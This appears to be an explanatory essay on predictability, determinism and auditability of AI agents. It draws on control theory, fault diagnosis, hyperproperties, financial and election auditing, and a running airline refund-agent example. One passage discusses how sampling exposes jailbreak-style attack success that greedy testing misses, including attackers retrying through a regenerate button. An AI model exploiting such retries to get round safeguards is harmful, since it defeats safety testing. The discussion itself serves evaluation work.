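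A passenger who has to cross the mountains can check the weather, then take car B on a good day and drive herself in fog. With car E, she knows only that the average is 62.5% and cannot tell a good day from a bad one. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions under which a system's good results can be forecast. More exactly, it is the largest share of cases in which the expected validity is at least some level ω and the forecasting penalty is at most some level σ.

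A test that reported only average success would rank the six cars equally, and so would a test of determinism if all six were deterministic. Car E could brake at the same instant and fail at the same bend every time it repeated a trip in the same conditions, but its passengers would still have no warning of a failure on a new road.

Predictability isn't enough by itself, because a car that crashes on every trip has an unpredictability of zero. The paper therefore looks for systems that do well on both validity and predictability.

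The paper also connects predictability to liability, which often depends on whether someone could have foreseen a harm. It argues that the test should be whether any available and diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the system's designers did not. On that view, an airline whose records show the agent failing on codeshare flights month after month would have trouble claiming that the next such failure was unforeseeable. Forecasts based on past cases may still fail on requests unlike any the agent has handled before.

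### The case against determinism as a goal

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that treating determinism as the normal way to run and test language models does harm. It distinguishes three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means that the same prompt gives exactly the same output, whatever else the server is doing. Distributional reproducibility means that individual outputs may differ but the frequencies of different outcomes stay the same. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the task result stays the same when someone repeats or slightly rewords a request.

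A system can meet a stricter goal and miss a weaker one, even though these goals are presented as a scale from strictest to weakest. An agent that reliably grants a justified refund on 60% of attempts is distributionally reproducible but semantically unstable, because the passenger's result depends on luck. A bitwise deterministic agent can also be semantically unstable if it grants the refund to a passenger who writes "four hours late" and refuses one who writes "delayed by four hours". Each passenger would get the same answer however often she resent her message.

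Joshi and colleagues' main argument about safety is that testing one fixed output per prompt hides rare failures. Let q be the probability that a single sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. The probability of at least one harmful answer in k independent samples is

r = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the chance q that a sampled answer is unsafe is 1%, the chance r that at least one of 16 samples is unsafe is about 15%. A tester who uses greedy choice sees only one answer per prompt, and if that answer is safe, the tester records no risk for the prompt. Suppose the airline tests its agent with greedy choice and then runs it with sampling. If 1% of sampled answers to a common type of request promise money that the airline doesn't owe, the test can find none of these promises, yet the agent will make about 1,000 of them in every 100,000 requests of that type.

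This argument is correct and needs no experiment, but the numbers that accompany it are much weaker evidence. One table compares the share of attack prompts that succeed against a model's greedy answer with the share that succeed at least once in eight sampled answers. The figures are 3% and 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and 60% and 75% for Phi-2, a small and less capable model. Joshi and colleagues conclude that stronger models look safest under greedy testing, which misses a larger part of their risk. But according to the table's caption, the pattern comes from "our simulations", so the figures illustrate the claim and aren't evidence that real models behave this way. The values in a table on reasoning are also described as simulated, and a chart of accuracy against the number of samples is labelled "Placeholder".

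Even if the figures were measurements, the comparison would be uneven because it sets eight sampled answers against one greedy answer. If every prompt had a 4% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, eight attempts would succeed against 28% of prompts. A single sampled answer would then be hardly more likely to be harmful than a greedy one, at 4% against 3%. If the risk were concentrated in a few prompts, the rate per sampled answer would be higher, up to 28%. A fair comparison would report the rate for a single sampled answer next to the greedy one. The figure for eight attempts still matters for a chatbot with a "regenerate" button, since an attacker can keep pressing it.

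Another experiment tests 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The researchers reworded the test questions in three ways and divided each model's average accuracy on the reworded versions by its accuracy on the originals. With greedy choice, GPT-4o's ratio was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the task. It rose to between 0.87 and 0.93 when they took the most common of ten sampled answers. Most other models showed a similar gap, though Vicuna-7B did slightly better with greedy choice on one task. The reporting is careless in places; for Llama-3 8B, the text gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 but also lists a score of 0.80.

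If the gap is real, the vote probably explains much of it. Joshi and colleagues give an example in which each sample has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote over nine samples is right about 73% of the time, while greedy choice may give the wrong answer every time. But a vote can also be deterministic. If the software fixes the ten seeds and runs on a deterministic engine, the same question gives the same ten samples and the same winner.

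### What remains of the dispute

Engineers value determinism mainly because it makes faults repeatable. If an agent goes wrong in one run out of fifty, an engineer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and after attempting a fix, can't easily tell whether it worked or the fault just didn't come up. If the seed was recorded and the engine is deterministic, repeating the failed run once reproduces the fault.

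Determinism also helps with regression tests, in which engineers run the same requests before and after a change and compare the results. If the engine is deterministic, every difference comes from the change and none from chance. Engineers still have to judge which differences matter, because a new version of a model will reword many answers harmlessly, and the airline mostly cares about requests that used to be granted and are now refused. Similarly, two auditors who run the same test on the same configuration get the same results, so any disagreement between them is about what the results mean.

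Joshi and colleagues accept nearly all of this, despite the claim in their subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". They call byte-level repeatability non-negotiable for regression tests and for forensic and scientific audits that need an exact replay, and they recommend fixed random seeds for evaluations. They object to greedy choice, which is only one way of being deterministic. An engine with repeatable arithmetic can draw a thousand samples from a thousand recorded seeds to show how often the agent refuses a justified refund. Anyone can then reproduce each refusal. For an auditor, this is better than a single greedy answer or a thousand samples that nobody can draw again.

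Joshi and colleagues disagree with Thinking Machines Lab about whether determinism should be the default. They say the lab treats nondeterminism as a bug to fix everywhere, whereas they would keep bitwise determinism for special purposes, partly because it slows the server down. They note that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM still cause noticeable slowdowns. Xin and colleagues found a much smaller slowdown in tests of their own system, Detent, as long as its settings suited the traffic, so speed is now a weaker objection.

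If the airline used greedy choice for its customers as well as its tests, resending a message would never change the answer, so the tests would show exactly what each tested message will get. But rewording a message could still change the answer, and the airline would have to test many wordings of each request to see that variation.

### A manufacturing rule that requires identical outputs

The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in the manufacture of medicines, makes determinism a condition of use in "critical applications", which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission opened a consultation on the draft on 7 July 2025, as Mondaq's *EU Consults On New GMP Rules For AI In Pharma Manufacturing* reports. The draft text, in *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, allows only models that are static, meaning they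 don't learn during use, and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. It therefore says companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them elsewhere if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft gives inspectors a clear test. If they run the stored test data through the model again and the results differ from the stored ones, something has changed. But identical inputs are rare on a production line. A camera that photographs the same vial twice will record two slightly different images, and a deterministic model may accept the vial in one and reject it in the other.

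Other parts of the draft do more to make a model's behaviour predictable. The manufacturer must describe the full range of inputs the model will meet, including rare variations, and divide it into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by type of defect. The test data must cover every subgroup and be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. In use, the manufacturer must monitor whether inputs still fall within the described range. The draft also asks the manufacturer to consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence in a result is very low. Without requiring identical outputs, these rules establish what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a validity envelope and keep the model inside it.

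The draft's argument for banning language models because they are not deterministic has also become harder to defend. Two months after the consultation opened, Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make a language model's outputs bitwise identical. A model run this way with frozen weights is static and, in the draft's sense, deterministic, yet the draft excludes language models by name. The draft's own rules provide a better reason for caution, because a manufacturer can plausibly describe the range of images that a camera above a conveyor belt will produce, but could hardly do the same for everything that staff might type into a chatbot.

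The ban also excludes systems that might do better than what they replace. Under the draft, a model must perform at least as well as the existing process, which may be a person inspecting vials. A probabilistic model with a low, well-measured error rate could meet that standard and would still be excluded. People don't give identical outputs either, and the draft addresses this by requiring manufacturers to monitor the consistency of operators who make decisions with a model's help, as they would in any other manual process.

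The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the ban on language models in the draft Annex 22. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models, and how reliably guardrails (software that checks or blocks a model's outputs) can stop invented data. It also asked whether some critical decisions would remain unsafe to give to these models under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), dated 5 August, describes the annex as an unadopted draft, so the ban remains a proposal.

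### Bank guidance that leaves generative AI out

US bank regulators also left generative AI out of a major document, citing its novelty and rapid change rather than variation in its outputs. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, says that generative and agentic AI models are outside the guidance's scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote doesn't mention randomness or repeatability.

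SR 26-2, the bank guidance, treats determinism almost in the opposite way to the draft Annex 22, which allows AI in critical work only if it is deterministic. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. A simple deterministic process, such as rule-based software with no such theory behind it, doesn't count as a model, so the guidance doesn't require model-risk management for it.

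For the models it does cover, the guidance relies on evidence about results. Banks compare a model's estimates with what later happened, decide what range of performance is acceptable, and keep monitoring as customers and markets change. Independent experts challenge the model's assumptions. When a vendor won't disclose its code or data, the bank should still monitor the product and analyse its outcomes. A bank could do much of this with a language model that answers differently each time. For example, if the model decided refund disputes, the bank could compare a sample of its decisions with what the bank's policy required.

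Leaving these systems out lets the agencies avoid fixing expectations for a technology that may look different in a year, and lets banks choose controls to suit each use. The Federal Reserve says a bank's existing risk management should guide its controls for anything the document doesn't cover. But this gives auditors no shared criteria, so two banks could hold the same kind of agent to very different standards. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

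The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the guidance jointly with other agencies. Its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

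## Controlling a system and observing it are different properties

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, treats the ability to control a system and the ability to observe it as separate properties, each with its own test. The engineer Rudolf Kalman defined both in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, calling them controllability and observability. A bank that monitors a vendor's model without access to its code can observe the results but can't change how the model works. A driver with a broken speedometer can still speed up and slow down without being able to read the speed.

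Both definitions refer to a system's state, which for Kalman is the smallest record of the past needed to predict the system's future behaviour, given its future inputs. For two blocks of metal cooling in a room, the state is their two temperatures, and it doesn't matter how the blocks became hot.

### The two rank tests

The exact results apply to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the inputs. In steps of one minute, such a system follows two equations:

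x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x(k) is the state after k minutes, u(k) is the input that an operator chooses, and y(k) is what the instruments show. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes which parts of the state the instruments measure.

The system is controllable if, from every starting state, some series of inputs brings the state to zero in finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the equations and the inputs can always calculate the starting state from a finite series of readings.

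With two state variables, both properties come down to simple algebra. After two minutes the state is

x(2) = A²x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1).

The operator can't change the first term but can add any multiple of AB and any multiple of B. If AB and B point in different directions, the right multiples reach every point in the plane. If they lie along one line, the operator can move the state only along that line. For observation, suppose the inputs are zero. The first two readings are Cx(0) and CAx(0), which give two equations in two unknowns. These equations have a single solution unless one row, C or CA, is a multiple of the other.

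Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) gives the general tests for a state with n variables. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, and observable exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. The rank is the number of independent columns, which equals the number of independent rows. B appears only in the first test and C only in the second, so controllability doesn't depend on what the instruments measure, and observability doesn't depend on what the operator can change.

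### Control without observation

Let the state be the temperatures of the two blocks, in degrees above room temperature. Each minute, block 1 keeps half of its excess heat and block 2 keeps 80%, so A = diag(0.5, 0.8). At the end of each minute, a device heats or cools both blocks by the same amount, so B = (1, 1). The only thermometer is on block 1, so C = (1, 0).

The columns of the controllability matrix are B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.8). Its determinant is 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3, which isn't zero, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. Suppose the blocks start at 4 and 10 degrees above room temperature. In the first minute they cool to 2 and 8, and the operator lowers both by another 18, leaving −16 and −10. In the second minute both drift back to −8, and the operator adds 8, which brings them exactly to room temperature.

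The rows of the observability matrix are C = (1, 0) and CA = (0.5, 0). The second row is half the first, so the rank is 1 and the system isn't observable. With the device switched off, the thermometer reads 4, 2, 1 and so on, whether block 2 started at 10 degrees or at 100.

To work out the inputs −18 and 8, the operator had to know the temperature of block 2, which the thermometer doesn't show. A system is controllable if suitable inputs exist, even if the operator can't find them. Kalman similarly notes that the fastest way of bringing a system to zero may be impossible in practice if nobody can measure the whole state in time.

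Here the operator can wait, because block 2 cools whatever anyone does. An uncertainty of 10 degrees shrinks to about a tenth of a degree in 20 minutes. But suppose block 2 is a faulty battery whose excess heat grows by 20% a minute. Starting at 10 degrees, it reaches about 383 degrees in 20 minutes, while the thermometer on block 1 shows practically zero. The system is still controllable, so the right inputs would cool the battery, but the operator can't tell from the thermometer that they are needed.

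### Observation without control

Now let the device heat or cool only block 1, so B = (1, 0), and let the instrument show the sum of the two temperatures, so C = (1, 1). The blocks cool as before. The controllability matrix has columns (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so its rank is 1. The operator cannot affect block 2, which cools from 10 degrees to 8, then 6.4.

The observability matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.8), determinant 0.3 and rank 2, so one instrument is enough to find both temperatures. If the device is off and the first two readings are 14 and 10, then x₁ + x₂ = 14 and 0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 10, which gives x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 10. This works only because the blocks cool at different rates. If both lost half their heat each minute, the sum would go from 14 to 7 to 3.5 however the heat was divided between them. Kalman gives the corresponding example for control, in which one shared input cannot steer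 two identical units separately.

Swapping the roles of B and C in the blocks with one thermometer gives the blocks with the shared reading. In general, forming this "dual system" also requires transposing A (exchanging its rows and columns), but that makes no difference here. Kalman proved that a system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable, so every theorem about control yields one about observation. But duality links a property of one system to a property of another, so a controllable system need not itself be observable, as the block with no thermometer shows.

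Kalman proved that the state of any linear system divides into four parts: one that is both controllable and observable, one that is only controllable, one that is only observable, and one that is neither. An experimenter who starts the system from rest and compares its inputs with its outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable.

One of Kalman's examples is a small electrical network containing a coil and a capacitor. One combination of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the applied voltage but has no effect on the current. Another affects the current but doesn't respond to the voltage, so if it starts at zero it stays there. If the components are matched, the network draws the same current from rest as a plain resistor would, so no test that starts from rest can reveal the coil. An auditor who can only send requests to a language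 model and read the answers is in a similar position, although the theorem covers only linear systems.

The airline can also have one ability without the other. If its payment software blocks unapproved refunds above $500, it controls that outcome without learning why the agent attempted the refund. An airline that logs every step but can't stop a payment can observe the agent's actions without controlling them. Observation without control is usually better for an outside auditor, because an auditor who could change the agent's decisions would end up checking its own work.

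### Faults that give warning and faults that don't

Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) note in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that engineers often design a system's controller separately from its diagnostic equipment, although the controller can affect which faults can be detected. They studied discrete-event systems, which move from state to state through separate events and can branch. A customer-service agent fits this description better than a cooling block does, because messages arrive, tools return records, and at some points more than one thing can happen next. Logs or sensors record some events but not others.

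In this theory, an observer knows every run the system is capable of but sees only the recorded events. A hidden fault is *diagnosable* if the observer can always detect it within a bounded number of steps after it happens. *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* (Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, 2008) defines this precisely. There must be a number n such that, once a fault has happened and at least n more events have been recorded, every possible run with the same record contains the fault, so the observer can be certain it happened.

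Genc and Lafortune (2009), in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*, studied faults that an observer can foresee. Cassez and Grastien (2013) restate that paper's definition in *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*. A fault is *predictable* if there is a number n such that every run that leads to the fault passes through an earlier point where the observer can be certain the fault will occur within n more steps. The observer can be certain if every fault-free run that has produced the same record will reach the fault within n more steps, however it continues. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, because the observer must be certain and must get the warning every time.

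Every predictable fault is diagnosable. Once the record guarantees that the fault will occur within n steps, the observer can wait n steps and then know it has happened. Miao, Jančar and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*, credit this result to Genc and Lafortune. Jéron and colleagues extend it from single faults to patterns of events. Not every diagnosable fault is predictable, as a very small system can show.

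Suppose a system starts with a recorded event a. It then either suffers a hidden fault and emits b forever, or stays sound and emits c forever. The only possible records before the fault are the empty one and a. Both are compatible with a run that stays sound, so an observer cannot predict the fault. But no sound run contains a b, so the first b reveals it. If both branches emit b, the record is the same with or without the fault, so an observer can never detect it. The table also includes a version in which an event w replaces a whenever the fault is coming.

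| Record with the fault | Record without it | Predictable | Diagnosable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, b, b, … | a, c, c, c, … | No | Yes, at the first b |
| a, b, b, b, … | a, b, b, b, … | No | No |
| w, b, b, b, … | a, b, b, b, … | Yes, at w | Yes, at the first b |

### What better records can change

Suppose a software fault at the airline drops the flight record from the text that the model receives in one chat in fifty, at random. If the log shows only that the agent looked up the flight, faulty and sound chats leave the same entries. Once the airline also logs the length of the text passed to the model, it can identify the faulty chats at the next entry. The fault is now detectable, but it still affects one chat in fifty, and nobody can predict which one.

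Better records can also make a fault predictable if faulty runs differ from sound ones before the fault occurs. Cassez and Grastien describe a system in which sound runs always produce an event b before time 2. Faulty runs produce an event c at time 3, and the fault follows at time 5 or later. Without timestamps, an observer can't predict the fault until c appears. With a clock, the observer knows at time 2 that the fault is coming, because b hasn't occurred. In the example where the branches separate only at the fault itself, extra logging can't provide a warning because nothing distinguishes the branches earlier.

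Real systems usually contain both kinds of fault. Miao and colleagues consider the usual definition too strict for large systems, because one unforeseeable fault makes the whole system count as unpredictable. They propose a weaker property that requires at least one fault scenario to be predictable with certainty. For example, the airline might get reliable warning of failures caused by an overloaded database but no warning of failures caused by an unlucky draw of tokens. The weaker property is harder to check and, unlike the usual one, does not guarantee that faults are diagnosable, even in a correspondingly weaker sense.

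Recording everything would be simplest, but it costs money and may expose customers' data. Yin and Lafortune, in *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems*, study how to switch sensors on and off during operation while preserving a chosen property, such as diagnosability or predictability. An airline could similarly log full text only in chats where the agent is about to decide a refund.

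An auditor often can't be certain from a language model's outputs whether it is faulty. Suppose a faulty system always emits b, while a sound one emits b or c with equal probability at each step. A sound system could emit b any number of times in a row, so the fault isn't diagnosable under the strict definition. Yet a sound system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of emitting ten b's in a row, and each further b halves that chance. Bertrand, Haddad and Lefaucheux compare several definitions of diagnosability for probabilistic systems in *Foundation of Diagnosis and Predictability in Probabilistic Systems*. Language models are such systems, because sampling gives almost every output some chance of appearing in a sound run.

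Examining single runs can't show whether a fault is predictable, so Jéron and colleagues run two copies of the system's model side by side, allowing only pairs of runs with matching records. They look for a pair in which one copy is about to fail while the other can still avoid the fault. The record can give a reliable warning if and only if no such pair exists.

### Determinism is a claim about pairs of runs

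An auditor also can't tell from a single run whether a system is deterministic. If the agent refuses the passenger's request in one chat, the log looks the same whether the agent always refuses that request or refuses it half the time.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain this by separating two kinds of claim about a system, which they represent as the set of all its possible runs. A *trace property* is a condition on individual runs, and a system has it if every run meets the condition. One of their examples is a rule that a program must not write to the network after reading from a file. The airline's $500 rule is also a trace property, because an auditor can tell from each log alone whether the agent broke it. A *hyperproperty* is a condition on the whole set of runs, and may depend on how the runs relate to each other.

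Determinism is not a trace property, meaning a condition that each run meets or fails on its own. An agent that always refuses a certain request is deterministic, and so is one that always grants it. If determinism were a trace property, the refusal and the grant would both have to meet it. An agent that sometimes refuses and sometimes grants the request would then also count as deterministic, since each of its runs is one of those two, even though its response varies.

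The version of determinism in Clarkson and Schneider's paper comes from computer security and is called observational determinism. If T is the set of a system's runs, it requires that

for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] =_L t′[0], then t ≈_L t′.

Here t[0] is the first state of run t, and the subscript L stands for a user with low security clearance. The relation =_L means that this user can't tell two states apart, and ≈_L means the same for whole runs. So if two runs look the same to the user at the start, they must look the same throughout. This is meant to protect secrets, because a later difference could reveal something that only people with higher clearance should know. Qin and colleagues' definition for their engine Vosti has the same form, with the prompt and sampler state as the starting point.

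If two runs with the same input give different outputs, the system is not deterministic. This test requires identical inputs, including any date in the hidden instructions. Matching outputs can't prove that the system is deterministic on inputs nobody has tried.

The number of runs that an auditor must consider together depends on the claim. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) arranges some hyperproperties in a hierarchy by this number. Trace properties are at the lowest level because they can be checked one run at a time, and observational determinism is at the next because it requires comparing pairs of runs. An average can depend on every run. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a service whose average response time over all runs must be below one second. A single run, fast or slow, doesn't determine whether the service meets this requirement. An airline's claim that its agent wrongly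 refuses fewer than 1% of justified refunds is the same type of claim.

This affects how long the airline must keep its logs. Software that checks the $500 rule can examine each chat when it ends and then discard it. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), a monitor for observational determinism has to compare every pair of runs, so it must keep old runs to compare with later ones. If the airline deletes its chats after a week, nobody can discover that the agent refused a request in March that it had granted in February.

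Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing variation from a system can make it break a rule it used to follow. Their example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. If the program always outputs the secret bit instead, it does nothing it couldn't do before, but it now reveals the secret every time.

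Something similar could happen at the airline. Suppose the agent is allowed to send any refund request to a member of staff for a second look, and picks the requests at random. A new version always picks requests from passengers with foreign surnames. The old version could have made each of these choices, so checking individual chats would reveal nothing new. The new version may even be deterministic. Yet the airline now treats passengers differently depending on their names. Restricting a system's choices can never break a trace property such as the $500 rule, but an auditor has to check rules about fairness or secrecy again after such a change.

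### What software engineers mean by observability

Software engineers borrowed the word "observability" from control theory, and usually apply it to three kinds of data. Logs are time-stamped records of events, such as the agent looking up a flight. Metrics are measurements over time, such as the number of refunds per hour or the average response time. Traces follow one request through the programs that handle it and show how long each took. Such a trace may leave out the model's inputs, outputs and settings, which an auditor needs to investigate a refund.

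These data help engineers find out why a system is slow or failing, including in ways that nobody anticipated. When engineers call an agent observable, they usually mean that they collect plenty of useful data about it. Kalman's property is much stronger, because it requires the readings to determine the complete state.

More data doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to that guarantee. In the example with a thermometer on block 1, adding a thousand more thermometers to the same block would leave the rank at 1 and the temperature of block 2 unknown. With the shared reading, a single instrument was enough. Similarly, an airline could have hundreds of charts of response times and error counts but no record of which flight the agent looked up.

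The guarantee also depends on having the right equations. The calculation that turned readings of 14 and 10 into temperatures of 4 and 10 assumed that block 2 keeps 80% of its heat each minute. Suppose it really keeps 90%. The readings are then 14 and 11, and the same calculation gives temperatures of about 0.7 and 13.3 instead of the true 4 and 10. Two readings don't reveal the mistake, but a third does, because the equations predict 8.7 and the instrument shows 9.1. Engineers with a model of this kind can test and correct it.

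The theory of diagnosis rests on a similar assumption. Cassez and Grastien assume that a formal model of the monitored system is available. In the small example, an observer can diagnose the fault at the first b only because the model excludes sound runs that contain a b. If the real system produces such a run, the observer will report a fault that never happened.

A language model's weights and software specify its computation exactly, so someone who also has the complete input and the random numbers can recalculate the numbers inside the model. But the airline's auditor wants to know whether the agent had registered the four-hour delay when it refused, and no single number in the computation stands for that. To infer it from the logs, as an engineer infers the temperature of block 2, the auditor would need a tested mathematical model connecting what the agent had registered with what it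 later wrote or did, which ordinary observability software doesn't contain. In 1960, Kalman had only fragmentary results on control for random and non-linear systems. Mathematicians have since found tests for many non-linear systems, but those tests also start from known equations.

The airline can still confirm from its logs that the text given to the model included the delay, but it can't tell from them whether the agent overlooked the delay or misapplied the three-hour rule.

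## Whether a decision must be replayable to be auditable

On the strictest view of auditing, the airline's log is worth little unless someone can start from it and arrive at the refusal again. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* derives this view from what regulators, courts and auditors need when they review a decision. They have to reproduce it, verify how the system made it, and challenge it using only information that existed at the time. The argument has four steps:

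1. An auditor must be able to derive the decision again from the record.
2. That is possible only if the record allows a single result.
3. The record of a probabilistic system allows more than one.
4. So nobody can audit the decisions of a probabilistic system.

In mathematical terms, the paper requires zero uncertainty about the outcome once the record is known. In the usual notation this is

H(D | R) = 0,

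where D is the decision, R is the record, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the airline's record leaves a 60% chance of a grant and a 40% chance of a refusal, H is about 0.97 bits, almost as much as for the toss of a fair coin.

The requirement makes tampering detectable. Suppose an employee changes a grant to a refusal in the airline's database. If the record allows only one result, anyone who replays the request will get a grant and discover the change. A replay can't show what the agent originally decided if the record allows both results. The airline could also then blame any embarrassing refusal on chance.

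### Recording the randomness

The weakest of these claims is that a probabilistic system's record cannot determine its output. The paper makes an exception for fully recorded randomness, so its conclusion rules out only incomplete records, which is narrower than its title suggests.

The airline could now reduce H from 0.97 to zero by running the model on a deterministic engine and recording the seed, the settings and the exact text the model received. But the model's weights, the software and suitable hardware must remain available for as long as passengers can complain. The airline can arrange this if it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but if it buys access to a commercial model, it depends on the provider, which may retire the model within months or ignore the requested settings.

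Even a perfect replay can't show that the refusal was right, so the auditor still has to compare it with the three-hour rule.

Without the seed, the auditor can still run the request many times with everything else unchanged. If the system grants it in 60 of 100 runs, the auditor can report a fault, because chance can decide a request to which the airline's policy gives only one answer. The auditor can't tell from these runs which answer the passenger originally received or which one she should have received.

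### How auditors deal with human judgement

Auditors of company accounts do not normally re-derive every decision. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 1000* requires reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, and describes this as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance".

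Accounts depend heavily on judgement. Suppose a company estimates that customers will never pay $400,000 of the $10 million they owe. Another competent accountant might have put the figure at $350,000 or $500,000. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), accepts that some items have an "inherent level of variability" that further auditing can't remove. The auditor has to consider whether the estimate is reasonable and whether there are signs of bias. Auditors don't ask the finance director to redo the estimate from the same papers to check that the number is the same.

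Auditors sometimes repeat a company's work. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* lists recalculation, which means checking the arithmetic, and reperformance, which means independently carrying out a procedure that company staff first performed. It also lists inspecting documents, watching a process, questioning staff, getting written confirmation from outsiders, and looking for figures that don't fit the rest. Recalculation works well for loan interest, which has one right answer, but it can't determine which customers will pay.

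A defender of replay can answer that an opinion on a company's accounts is not an opinion on one decision. A $180 refund is too small to matter to an airline's accounts, and *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* explicitly excludes audits of whole populations. Reasonable assurance about the accounts therefore doesn't prove that anyone can audit the airline's refusal to pay the passenger's refund.

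But financial auditors also examine individual items without replaying them. One example in the PCAOB standard is inspecting records for evidence that someone authorized a transaction. A bank's auditor can establish that a particular loan complied with the lending policy and had the required approval, even if another loan officer might reasonably have turned the customer down. The auditor doesn't have to show that approving the loan was the only possible decision.

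Reproducibility still makes an audit easier. Verma and colleagues cite a list of six features that improve auditability: reproducibility, traceability, accessibility, transparency, understandability and explainability. They treat reproducibility as an aid to auditability rather than part of its definition.

### Checking the count instead of the machine

Elections provide a clearer case, because the result is a single decision that has to be right. Some electronic voting machines store votes only in their own memory. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, point out that such a machine leaves no independently created records to compare with its own. If it stores a vote for the wrong candidate, every recount of its memory will give the same wrong total, so replaying the count can't reveal the error.

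Rivest and Wack propose that voting systems should be *software-independent*, meaning that a hidden fault in the software cannot undetectably change the result of an election. Rivest's journal version, *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (2008), sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". A scanner that counts paper ballots is software-independent because officials can count the paper by hand.

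The hand count doesn't have to cover every ballot. Suppose the scanner has miscounted 50 of 1,000 boxes. If officials choose 60 boxes at random and count them by hand, they have about a 96% chance of opening at least one miscounted box. Rivest notes that such audits are statistical and can miss errors, but that a well-designed one will detect a fault with reasonable probability.

Testing the machine is a weaker substitute. Rivest and Wack recount an election in which officials expected a voting system to hold 10,000 votes when it could hold only 3,000. The system lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Tests of similar machines on election day would probably not have exposed the limit. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software has a similar weakness, since certified software can contain errors. So does proof that the airline's provider ran the declared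 model, since that model can also make errors.

Software independence also allows some randomness. Rivest accepts a system that breaks ties at random, as long as every result it might choose is legally valid given the votes cast. Whether variation is a problem therefore depends on the rules for the decision. The airline's agent may word a refusal in many ways, but the three-hour rule doesn't allow it to choose at random between granting and refusing.

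Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can correct a wrong result without rerunning the election. The refund case can meet a similar standard. If reliable flight data show a four-hour delay, the auditor can establish without rerunning the agent that the refusal was wrong and the airline owes the passenger $180.

### A lottery that outsiders can check

Some decisions are supposed to be random, so a reviewer can't compare the result with a correct answer. The US diversity visa lottery, for example, selects entrants who may then apply for permanent residence. *Public randomness, blockchains, and delay functions* (Bonneau, 2017) describes a bug in the 2012 lottery, where a program numbered the entries by region and then used these numbers to randomize their order. The State Department cancelled the results because the selection had not been random, and held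 another draw.

Publishing the visa lottery's program would not have been enough to let outsiders check the draw. An LSE post on accountable algorithms explains that a computer may take its randomness from the time of day, disk activity or mouse movements. An expert can confirm that the program chooses at random, but can't recreate those conditions later to confirm that the right person won. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposes designing such systems so that outsiders can check them, and uses the visa lottery as an example.

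Their approach relies on a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. An authority picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Nobody can work out the number from the hash if the number is long and random enough, and the authority can't later substitute a different number without changing the hash. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) shows how airport security could use this to choose passengers for searches:

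1. Before the checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret random number R and publish a commitment to it.
2. They roll dice in public to get a second number, S, and add the two to get the day's key, K = R + S.
3. When a passenger arrives, a published formula takes K and the passenger's name and returns "search" or "don't search".
4. At the end of the day, officials reveal R. Anyone can check it against the commitment, add S and repeat the calculation for any name.

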